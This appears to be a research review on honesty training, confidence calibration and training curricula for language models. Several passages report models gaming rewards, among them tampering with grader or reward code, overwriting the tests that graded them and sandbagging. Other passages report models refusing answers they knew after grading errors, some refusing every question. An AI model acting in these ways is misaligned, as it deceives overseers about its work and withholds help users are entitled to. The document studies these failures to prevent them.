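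Honesty training has also had some success with models that are dishonest to begin with. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic tested a range of methods on 32 models that showed different forms of dishonesty. Training a model to admit unrelated lies raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test. A separate output trained only for honesty, similar to a confession, did no better than making the model more honest in general. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that general honesty training was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers from models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain topics.

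*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* suggests that honesty may not be a single trait in models, which would make it harder to predict when honesty on one task will spread to others. Training mid-sized models on their own false but plausible reasoning had almost the same effects elsewhere as training them on true reasoning. This did not make them lie in general, so training a model to tell the truth about one thing may not make it honest in general either. Cheating does sometimes spread, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that move from easy exploits to tampering with their graders.

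### A curriculum that could be tested

An experiment on whether models report their own shortcuts could use tasks in which researchers have deliberately made a shortcut tempting and can record what the model does. It might have three stages.

| Stage | Tasks | What the grader compares the report with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factual questions, some with pressure to give a false answer | The answer the model usually gives when asked neutrally |
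| 2 | Short coding and writing tasks, some impossible without a shortcut | A log of the model's actions, or a program that checks the result |
| 3 | Long tasks with an early temptation and pressure to appear successful | A complete log of the model's actions |

After each attempt, the program would ask for eight separate reports on it and compare them. The reward would depend only on whether a report matched the record, and would apply only to the report, not the attempt. Attempts with and without a shortcut would count equally, so a model that reported a shortcut every time would score no better than one that answered at random.

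The curriculum would favour attempts where two to six of the eight reports were accurate. It would move to the next stage once the model reported at least 80% of its shortcuts and falsely confessed in no more than 5% of clean attempts. These thresholds are starting points. A model that can influence its own measured performance could distort any automatic curriculum's estimate of what the model still needs to learn.

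To find out whether the stages help, researchers would train the same model for the same number of updates in three ways: with the staged curriculum, with all the tasks in random order, and with only the first stage. Each version would need at least three runs.

The held-out check should cover kinds of misconduct that never appear in training, such as sandbagging and an objective instilled by earlier fine-tuning. Researchers would create these cases themselves, so they would know the truth about each one, but they would not use the results to adjust the curriculum. With 400 cases per method, the difference between two reporting rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point advantage would be fairly clear. Researchers should also measure false confessions and ordinary factual accuracy, since training on supplied errors badly damaged factual accuracy.

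If the staged model reported more of the unfamiliar misconduct than the model trained in random order, with no more false confessions, that would be the first good evidence for an honesty curriculum of this kind. If those two models did equally well and both beat the model trained on the first stage alone, the improvement would be due to the variety of tasks rather than their order. If none of the three improved on the original model, success with planted shortcuts would be a poor predictor of success with shortcuts that nobody had planted.

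## How can the choice of training questions distort a model's confidence?

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how often its answers were right during training. A difficulty filter changes that frequency by design, so a model can be well calibrated on the filtered questions and still be underconfident or overconfident in ordinary use. Filters can also remove the questions that best teach a model when to say "I don't know" and when to answer without hedging. A few hundred graded answers from real use can correct general underconfidence or overconfidence, but the model can't learn what the removed questions teach unless they go back into the training set.

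### The log-odds correction

Suppose a model has learned to state its true chance of being right on its training questions. That chance depends on how often its answers are right overall and on internal evidence about the particular answer, such as how strongly its calculations favour one name over another. Bayes' rule combines the two as odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

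odds = (share right / share wrong) × (frequency of the evidence among right answers / its frequency among wrong answers).

In use, the first fraction changes. If the second stays the same, taking logarithms and subtracting gives the correction. Writing L(x) for the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)),

L(actual chance) = L(stated confidence) + L(share right in use) − L(share right in training).

Suppose half of a model's answers were right in training and nine in ten are right in use. The overall odds of a right answer have risen from even to 9 to 1, so the odds implied by each confidence report are nine times too low. A report of 70% implies odds of 7 to 3, but the correct odds are 21 to 1, or about 95%.

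Harder questions in use have the opposite effect. If only a fifth of the model's answers are right, those it gives with 70% confidence are right only 37% of the time, so the model is badly overconfident.

| Stated confidence | Actual chance if 90% are right in use | Actual chance if 20% are right in use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% |
| 70% | 95% | 37% |
| 90% | 99% | 69% |

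The correction never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so a model that separates right answers from wrong ones keeps that ability. For a yes-or-no decision, applying the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. At λ = 3, where the answering threshold is 75%, a developer should show every answer with a stated confidence above 25% in the easier setting, but only those above 92% in the harder one.

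The correction does not remove errors that the model already made in training. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), they stay the same size in log-odds. For example, if the model said 70% when it should have said 80%, the corrected figure is 95% when it should be 97%.

### When the correction applies

Statisticians call this situation prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic program during an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more of the people with those symptoms have it, so the program's estimates of the probability of disease should rise.

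*Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts this with covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the chance of each outcome, given what the program can see, stays the same. Under covariate shift, a program with perfect estimates needs no correction.

A difficulty filter usually falls between the two. Suppose 80% of users' questions are easy and the model always gets them right, while 20% are medium and it gets them right half the time. The model is then right 90% of the time in use. The filter removes the easy questions, so the model is right 50% of the time in training.

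- If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, it says 50% to everything. The correction raises this to 90%, which is exactly right.
- If the model always recognises a medium question, its 50% on those questions is still right in use. The correction would make it badly overconfident.
- If it sorts each kind correctly 80% of the time, questions that look medium are right 75% of the time in use. The correction overshoots, but leaving the 50% alone is also wrong.

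The size of the problem therefore depends on how closely a model's confidence follows the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eleven commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model estimated a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, where their average estimate was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, but underconfident for the 20-year range, at 80.5% compared with 92.0%.

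This is the hard–easy effect found in people. The sorting artefact does not affect this result, because difficulty comes from the life tables. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, whose overconfidence rose by 0.17 points on average for each extra point of difficulty, compared with 0.73 for ordinary chat models. The figure would be about 1 for a model whose confidence did not change with difficulty.

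A model's confidence can follow difficulty closely when the prompt shows what makes a question hard. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the RLCR model got 44.4% of questions right on a mix like its training set, where many lacked supporting paragraphs, and 62.1% when it had all the paragraphs. Confidence based only on the training mix would have been about 18 points too low on the complete questions. The model's calibration error there was 3 points, presumably because it could see whether the prompt contained the paragraphs it needed.

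### Curriculum-induced shift in reinforcement learning

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) had already described this kind of bias in game-playing and driving agents. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, they called it curriculum-induced covariate shift. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that the agent cannot remove by learning more, such as whether the next stretch of road has invisible black ice. A curriculum that picks icy roads because they are hard could teach a car to drive very slowly in fair weather.

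One experiment shows how a biased choice of training levels can change an agent's decision. The agent goes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while the banana earns 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the banana averages 3.0 points, and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. But if a curriculum happened to pick levels where the apple was correct 90% of the time, the apple would average 2.7 and the banana 1.0, so the agent would wrongly learn to choose the apple.

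A standard curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct and did worse than choosing levels at random. The best results came from letting the curriculum choose the rooms while sampling which fruit was correct at its true frequency.

The driving experiment used racing tracks with hidden ice. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Training | Realistic amount of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
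|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 |
| Standard curriculum | 543 | 43 |
| Curriculum, with ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

SAMPLR, the team's method, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator redraws the hidden ice using its real-world probability, given what the agent has experienced so far, and the agent trains on the result. The agent therefore practises on difficult tracks without learning that ice is common. The method requires a simulator that can return to any state and knowledge of how common ice really is.

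The standard curriculum showed the agent less ice than random selection did. It selected tracks with high regret, and ice-free tracks tended to have more regret because the agent could gain more on them. A developer can't safely guess the direction of the bias from what a curriculum is meant to do.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a shift in the training mix matters only if the agent's observations leave the altered feature uncertain. The same condition probably applies to language models, so a change in the mix of questions would distort confidence only where the model cannot tell how hard a question is. Jiang's later thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes biased data as a drawback that accompanies a curriculum's benefits. Neither work studies stated confidence, so applying the result to language models is an inference.

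### Calibration after difficulty-filtered training

For their mathematics runs, Damani and colleagues kept only problems that an older model, LLaMA-8B, had solved at most 70% of the time. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-7B with the RLCR model.

| Test | Accuracy after training | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same filtered set | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
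| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.0% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.6% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.1% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.0% | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The calibration error is smallest on tests where the model's accuracy is close to its accuracy on the filtered set, and larger on both easier and harder tests. The direction of the error also fits this pattern, since the model is underconfident on the easier CommonsenseQA and overconfident on the harder SimpleQA. Only about 10% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.10 of the error there, and at least 0.24 must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, at least 0.42 of the error on SimpleQA is overconfidence.

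The change in accuracy does not fully explain these errors, though. A model that gave 69% confidence on every question would have an error of 0.57 on SimpleQA, close to the actual 0.54. On CommonsenseQA its error would be only 0.21, so the move from mathematics to everyday reasoning probably also lowered the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unfiltered problems, so these results cannot isolate the filter's effect.

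The original model's near-perfect score on CommonsenseQA may also overstate how well calibrated it is. The model trained on HotpotQA with a right-or-wrong reward gave almost every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%, and Damani and colleagues attribute its low calibration error on this test to the coincidence that about 90% of its answers were right.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used the same filter and report a purer case in *CALIBER*. One of their 30-billion-parameter models, trained with a method they call CoCA-lite, stated its confidence before reasoning. On mathematics, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests it gave almost the same figure every time. Their own method, also called CALIBER, asks for confidence both before and after reasoning. It rewards the early figure for matching the group's success rate and the later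 one for matching whether that answer was right.

| Test | CoCA-lite accuracy | Difference from its maths accuracy | CoCA-lite calibration error | CALIBER calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered maths | 82.8% | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

On each new test, CoCA-lite's calibration error almost exactly matches the change in its accuracy from the training mix. It looked as well calibrated as CALIBER on the training mix, so the problem shows up only on a test with a different mix or in a measure of discrimination. CALIBER's calibration carried over much better to science questions, but it was still far too confident about obscure facts. Finlay and colleagues suggest that judging a question before attempting it helps the model learn signs of difficulty,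 but they have not yet tested this directly.

Overconfidence probably depends more on the reward than on how the questions are filtered. When Finlay and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on the same problems with a right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error rose from 0.25 to 0.40 on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.42 on TriviaQA. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural result of rewarding whole answers for correctness, in which case it would occur with any mix of questions. But that argument can't explain why RLCR became underconfident on an easy test.

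Some models do not adapt their confidence to the training mix. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run with an RLCR-style reward in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 updates, while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, but the log-odds correction assumes that the model was calibrated in training, so a developer should check this before applying the correction.

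### The questions a filter removes

Jiang and colleagues assume that every situation the model meets in use has some chance of appearing in training. A filter that keeps only questions with pass rates between 25% and 75% breaks this assumption. It removes questions the model never solves, where "I don't know" is most clearly the right answer, and questions it always solves, from which it learns when not to hedge.

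Developers often discard questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because a right-or-wrong reward gives no update when every rollout scores the same. A reward that scores stated confidence can still give an update on these questions. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and four come with 90% confidence and four with 10%. Under the Brier penalty, the confident answers lose 0.81 each and the doubtful ones 0.01, so the update strongly favours low confidence. On a question the model solves half the time, both confidence levels lose 0.41 on average, so training does not consistently favour either. Discarding questions with uniform results can therefore remove the strongest training signal for confidence.

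A model that based its confidence only on the question would never need to state a confidence below 25% or above 75% on this filtered set. If a developer then showed users only answers with a stated confidence above 90%, users might not see even the answers the model always gets right.

The discarded questions can make up most of the data. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled 50 answers to each maths problem and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, which is possible only when all 50 answers to a problem are correct or all are wrong.

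*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) found that models trained only on solvable problems could not reliably recognise unsolvable ones. Adding unsolvable problems to the training raised detection to 84.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model. A penalty that discouraged refusals then lowered detection only to 81.5%, while accuracy on solvable problems rose by two points. Without unsolvable problems in the training, the same kind of penalty cut a smaller model's detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%.

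This supports keeping examples that call for abstention, but an unsolvable problem differs from one that is merely too hard. An unsolvable problem has a flaw the model could find, such as a contradiction or a missing number, whereas a question beyond the model's ability may look ordinary. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) builds flawed problems by deleting key facts or adding unrealistic conditions. Such problems therefore replace only some of what a filter removes.

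### Keeping some unfiltered questions

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the training set for an unfiltered sample of the questions users would ask. This restores the kinds of question that filtering removed, but a small share hardly changes the model's general level of confidence. In the earlier example, the model answers 50% of filtered questions correctly and 90% of questions in use. If a quarter of the training questions are unfiltered, it gets 60% right in training. By the log-odds formula, answers it gives with 70% confidence are still right 93% of the time in use. If half the training questions are unfiltered, those answers are right 90% of the time.

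The mix of training questions need not be natural if it covers the whole range of difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that their models originally gave fewer than 5% of answers with confidence below 50%, so reinforcement learning had few examples of low confidence to reinforce. Their method, CalibSFT, first trains the model to imitate equal numbers of examples at every target confidence. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong answers, but reasoning only from right ones.

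Running CalibSFT before RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with no loss of accuracy. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy across tests also rose, from 0.77 to 0.96 for maths and from 0.51 to 0.73 for the other subjects. The model's confidence should therefore depend less on the mix of training questions, although the remaining error of 0.18 on other subjects shows that the problem isn't solved.

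### Reweighting the confidence reward

A developer can also keep the curriculum and change how much each answer counts towards the confidence reward. If 500 of 1,000 training answers are right but 900 would be right in use, each right answer gets a weight of 1.8 and each wrong one a weight of 0.2. For evidence that goes with a right answer 70% of the time in training, the best report under the weighted Brier penalty is

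(0.7 × 1.8) / (0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 95%,

the same as the log-odds correction gives. It also relies on the same assumption about the evidence. Weighting each type of question by how common it is in use avoids that assumption, if the developer can identify the types.

Reweighting adds noise, because the 1,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones. It also can't make up for questions that never appear. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which would cancel a weight applied to all of them, but Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both omit this division.

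### Recalibrating on real use

The most dependable way to correct a model's confidence level is to grade a sample of its answers from real use. If about 90% of the answers are right, grading 500 gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The sample must include answers the model withheld, since the answers it showed are more likely to be right. Accuracy should also be measured separately for each subject, because one correction cannot suit both easy trivia and difficult medical questions.

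Calibrating a model on a convenient substitute for the real questions can fail even when the model ranks its answers well. Terven and colleagues found this when they moved their trained check from TriviaQA to another set of factual questions.

Some methods estimate the new mix from a program's ungraded outputs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that overconfident outputs need calibrating first, so a developer would still need some graded answers.

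The log-odds formula also requires the share of training answers that were right, and the filter's target is a poor estimate of it. *DARE* (2026) found that filters set to target 50% difficulty kept many questions far from that level, and that their estimates got worse after about 40 updates. Finlay and colleagues' larger models got more than 80% right on problems that LLaMA-8B had solved at most 70% of the time. A developer should record the trained model's own results, especially near the end of training.

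### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt tells the model how sure it needs to be before answering, but does not correct its estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose the penalty is λ = 9, which sets the threshold at 90%. If the model believes its chance of being right is 70% when it is really 95%, it will decline a question it should answer.

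Models may also ignore the stakes, as most of the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested in 2025 did. A developer could address the actual error by telling the model how often it is right on questions like the user's. But the developer would first have to measure that rate, and could then use it to correct the model's confidence directly.

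## What else does a model learn from the order of training and the measure of difficulty?

A curriculum can introduce biases other than miscalibration. Every practical measure of difficulty also picks up something else, such as wordiness or a grader's mistakes, and the curriculum then selects for that too. The order of tasks can also have a lasting effect, especially if early training makes a behaviour so rare that later training has no examples of it to reinforce.

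### What each measure picks up by accident

According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), the difficulty of a piece of training data has no generally accepted definition. Curriculum designers mostly use one of four substitutes.

| Measure | What else can make a question look hard | Risk when training honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer or reasoning | A task that needs a long output, or a prompt that invites long reasoning | The model pads its reasoning before it abstains |
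| The model's own pass rate | A grader that rejects right answers on some topics | The model gives up topics it knows |
| Human labels | Anything that is hard for people but easy for models | The model practises abstaining on the wrong questions |
| Another model's judgement | Long or formal wording | The model treats long questions as ones to decline |

Output length is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect, but it can mislead. In *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), one large model working with lists of 80 numbers needed more text to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at finding a subset that adds up to a target. The subset problem is far harder for a conventional computer, but sorting requires the model to write out the whole list.

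Auto-CEI gives "I don't know" more credit after longer reasoning, which may teach a model to add unnecessary steps. There is some evidence that such habits carry over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with many different graders. When the grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The extra length is not always padding, though. With another grader, Llama's answers to one set of questions doubled in length, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

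Grading errors distort pass rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one study, rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, so a science question that the model always answers correctly could appear to be of medium difficulty.

Judges that are language models more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right on one topic, where the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, and 60% right on another, where the judge accepts only a quarter of the right ones. The measured pass rates are 60% and 15%. A filter that keeps topics with pass rates between 25% and 75% would drop the second topic and keep the first, where two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong.

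These errors also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A curriculum that relied on such a judge could record steady progress in a model that had only become more convincing.

### How twelve verdicts can remove a topic

Yue and Vance show how much damage a few grading mistakes on one topic can do. Their models received 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12.

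After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but still named nearly all present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten them.

To confirm the cause, they copied the verdicts of a different judge and changed only those on the twelve answers.

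| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The problem was not visible in the overall figures. Models trained by judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often withheld 26.6. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared a doubt about former states.

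None of these runs used a curriculum, but a difficulty filter controls how many questions of each kind a model trains on. If four rejected answers out of 750 can make a model give up most of a topic, a small change in which questions the filter selects could determine whether that happens.

Yue and Vance also tried a grader that needs no outside knowledge and accepts whichever answer most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. Training with this grader earned, on average, almost exactly the same true reward as training with the answer key, and the models lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. A curriculum could use the same agreement to estimate difficulty, but it would rate a question as easy if the model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

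### Do the measures agree?

Human ideas of difficulty often fail to predict what models find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty β together. It assumes that the chance of a right answer is

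1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

so a question's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it.

Harder questions tended to have longer answers on MATH (correlation 0.56) but shorter ones on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects (−0.28). Harder school word problems tended to have more reasoning steps (0.49), but on MATH the number of steps had almost no correlation with difficulty (−0.08).

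The choice matters because skills did not carry over well between difficulty levels. Kordi and colleagues divided questions into ten groups by difficulty and trained models on one group each. The models improved most on groups of similar difficulty, and sometimes did worse on distant groups than before training.

The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" had similar problems in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on Indian financial regulation. Annotators assigned the labels by counting reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models.

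Another model's difficulty ratings may be no better. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, had language models write quiz questions for university students and rate the difficulty of each one. The models rated longer questions as harder, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often students answered incorrectly. The test was weak because no student missed about 70% of the questions, which left little variation to predict. It also measured difficulty for students rather than for models.

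In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) argue for using human data to measure difficulty. They tried to predict how difficult each problem was from the internal states of 60 models. The highest correlation was 0.88 for competition problems rated by human results and 0.58 for school problems rated by other models' results. During reinforcement learning on one small model, the signal for human-rated difficulty held steady or grew stronger, while the signal for model-rated difficulty faded.

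The researchers conclude that human ratings are the more stable guide. But the two kinds of rating came from different sets of problems, so the problems could explain the gap. They also followed only one random seed and did not build a curriculum from either kind of rating.

Wu and colleagues built curricula that all went from easy to hard, with three runs for each measure of difficulty. Their own measure, LLM Complexity, is based on a model's accuracy when its reasoning is cut off at various lengths. A problem counts as complex if the model needs a lot of text to get it right. They then trained a small Qwen3 model on worked solutions to classic computing problems.

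| Order of training | Accuracy on problem types in training | On new types |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| Random | 41.8% ± 2.6 | 41.7% ± 1.4 |
| By a computer's running time | 38.9% ± 0.8 | 41.3% ± 2.2 |
| By length of the worked solution | 44.2% ± 1.0 | 45.4% ± 4.0 |
| By LLM Complexity | 44.4% ± 0.8 | 48.3% ± 5.1 |

On the trained types, ordering by running time did worse than random order by about as much as the best measure did better. Ordering by length did almost as well as the new measure on these types, and on new types the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs. A designer should therefore compare any proposed measure with random order before relying on it.

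The source of difficulty labels is also worth checking. Wu and colleagues describe the labels in one mathematics dataset as human annotations, but GPT-4o assigned them using a guide for rating competition problems.

### Why the same tasks can leave a different model

Training is path-dependent if the same tasks in a different order produce a different model. In a toy example, one number, starting at 0, represents a model's tendency to answer when it is unsure. Each task of type A moves the number a tenth of the way towards 1, and each task of type B moves it a tenth of the way towards −1.

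If the two types alternate for forty tasks, the number ends within about 0.05 of zero. Twenty A tasks followed by twenty B tasks leave it at −0.77, and the opposite order leaves it at 0.77. The later tasks have more effect, but the earlier ones still have some, since twenty B tasks alone would have moved the number to −0.88.

Testing every order on a real model is impossible, since even eight batches of data have 40,320 possible orders. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, found a way to estimate the result without retraining:

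1. Train the model once in any order and save a copy after each batch.
2. For every saved copy and every batch, calculate the update that the batch would cause. Eight batches require 64 such calculations.
3. For a new order, add up the stored updates in that order. Correct each one for the distance between the estimated model and the saved copy.

The correction assumes that an update changes smoothly as the model's parameters change. If θ is the saved copy, γ the estimated model and Γ the update, then

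Γ(γ) ≈ Γ(θ) + (γ − θ) × Γ′(θ).

Yang and colleagues tested their method for estimating the effect of training order on a model with 636 million parameters, using Wikipedia text split into 256 batches. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Random order gave 1.370, the best conventional curriculum 1.365, and the best order found with their estimates 1.318. The estimates were typically off by 0.02 to 0.04, so the method can find fairly large effects but can't distinguish random order from the conventional curriculum. It has only been tested on predicting text, and honesty may not respond to order in the same way.

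There is less evidence about how order affects confidence. Jia and colleagues conclude that easy-to-hard training produces more cautious models and that the reverse order produces more confident ones. However, their two perplexity measures suggest the opposite, since models trained from low to high perplexity ended up more certain of their own words. They measured word probabilities and did not test whether the models abstained more.

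### Do bad habits spread from early tasks?

Concern about how early tasks affect a model's character goes back to a 2024 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained language models on a sequence of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, beginning with flattery. Models that had learned to exploit the early tasks behaved worse on later ones and, in rare cases, tampered with the code that calculated their reward. The models are now old, but the experiment showed that a curriculum could teach misconduct in small steps.

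Easier forms of cheating could make tampering common enough for training to reinforce it. If they raise its rate from one in 10,000 rollouts to one in 100, the share of groups of eight rollouts that contain at least one example rises from under 0.1% to about 8%. An honesty curriculum might use the same process to increase admissions of error, so its designer has to check which behaviours the early tasks make more common.

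Later work adds some support. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tasks in which a flaw in the grader rewarded any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage was greater when the flaw offered more reward and when the model already triggered it more often. In another study they cover, models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Cheating became established in two of six runs with an earlier priming stage and in two of eight without one. Performance collapsed in the primed runs but only stopped improving in the others. With so few runs, these results are weak evidence at most.

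In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note two further findings from 2025. Training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly, and this can also happen in realistic post-training. One of the better defences is to say in the prompt that the task calls for the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to carry it over to other situations. A designer who can't remove every flaw from the early tasks could try this defence.

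These results show that bad habits can spread, but most do not show that training order is the cause. A model trained on the same flawed tasks in random order might turn out just as badly, and comparing models that did and did not see those tasks cannot rule this out.

### Does later training erase early effects?

The toy example suggests that early effects should fade, and some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues found that their model remembered later batches better and tended to forget earlier ones. Text similar to the test material also helped more when it came late in training.

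Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in fictional scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The documents still made a large difference after all the models went through the same post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without them.

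Two other results favour later training. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a final rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems was worse than the standard model before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to remove. They ran each condition only once and used no reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for the methods that most automatic curricula use.

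Reinforcement learning can make an early effect permanent, because it only reinforces what the model still does. When *KARL*'s first stage eliminated abstention, the second stage could not restore it. Che and colleagues' larger model, however, recovered from near-total refusal because it still occasionally answered. Early effects therefore seem most likely to last when they remove a behaviour completely. A developer can check for this by measuring how often each important behaviour occurs before moving to the next stage.

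Researchers are still far from a general theory. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists several open questions: which data orders lead to which kinds of model, whether some traits have to form early in training, and how much of the outcome is due to chance.

### Choices that no algorithm makes

An algorithm can adjust the mix of questions, but it can't correct for a topic that nobody put in the training pool. Yue and Vance's training set happened to include 17 questions about former capitals, and how the grader treated twelve answers determined what happened to hundreds of others.

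A person also has to choose the error penalty, because an algorithm can search for the mix of questions that works best at a given penalty but cannot determine how large the penalty should be. The effect of the penalty may depend on the order of training. If the questions with high penalties all come last, the model may carry the caution it learns from them over to ordinary questions.

The least obvious choice is what counts as a good admission. For example, a coding model that skipped the two slowest tests could report "I skipped the two slowest tests, so the login code is untested" or "My testing may have some limitations". Both statements are true, but only the first helps a reviewer decide what to do next. A grader that accepts either won't train the model to prefer the useful one, and a grader that rewards apologies may train the model to apologize. Yue and Vance found that models readily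 carry the form of an answer over to new questions, so the kind of admission a grader rewards could affect reports on every subject.

### How to test for these biases

One run per curriculum is not enough to show what the curriculum did. In Yue and Vance's study, four of six Qwen runs with the same settings and a correct answer key ended up refusing every question. If the chance of that outcome is two thirds, two runs with the same order would end differently 44% of the time. Anyone who tried two orders once each could easily mistake that difference for an effect of order.

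A better experiment would train the same starting model in four ways, with five random seeds for each:

- from easy to hard;
- from hard to easy;
- with an automatic curriculum;
- with the exact questions the automatic curriculum chose, in shuffled order.

The first two would use the same questions, and all four would have the same number of updates. Comparing the last two separates the effect of choosing questions from the effect of ordering them. If those two gave the same result, the algorithm's choice of questions would matter but its timing would not.

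If coverage varies by about 6 percentage points between seeds, then with five runs per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of 3.8 points, so a 10-point difference would be fairly clear. Researchers should also report every run separately, because an average of 50% coverage could mean that half the models answer everything and half refuse everything.

Researchers could test whether early effects fade by ending every model's training with the same block of mixed training and taking measurements before and after it. They could test the measure of difficulty by repeating the easy-to-hard runs with the questions ranked separately by pass rate, length and human labels.

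All these comparisons need separate results for each topic, using questions the model answered correctly before training. A second test with "I don't know" blocked would show whether the model had lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. A different grader from the one used in training should mark a sample of the answers and admissions, since the training grader would miss the same errors again.
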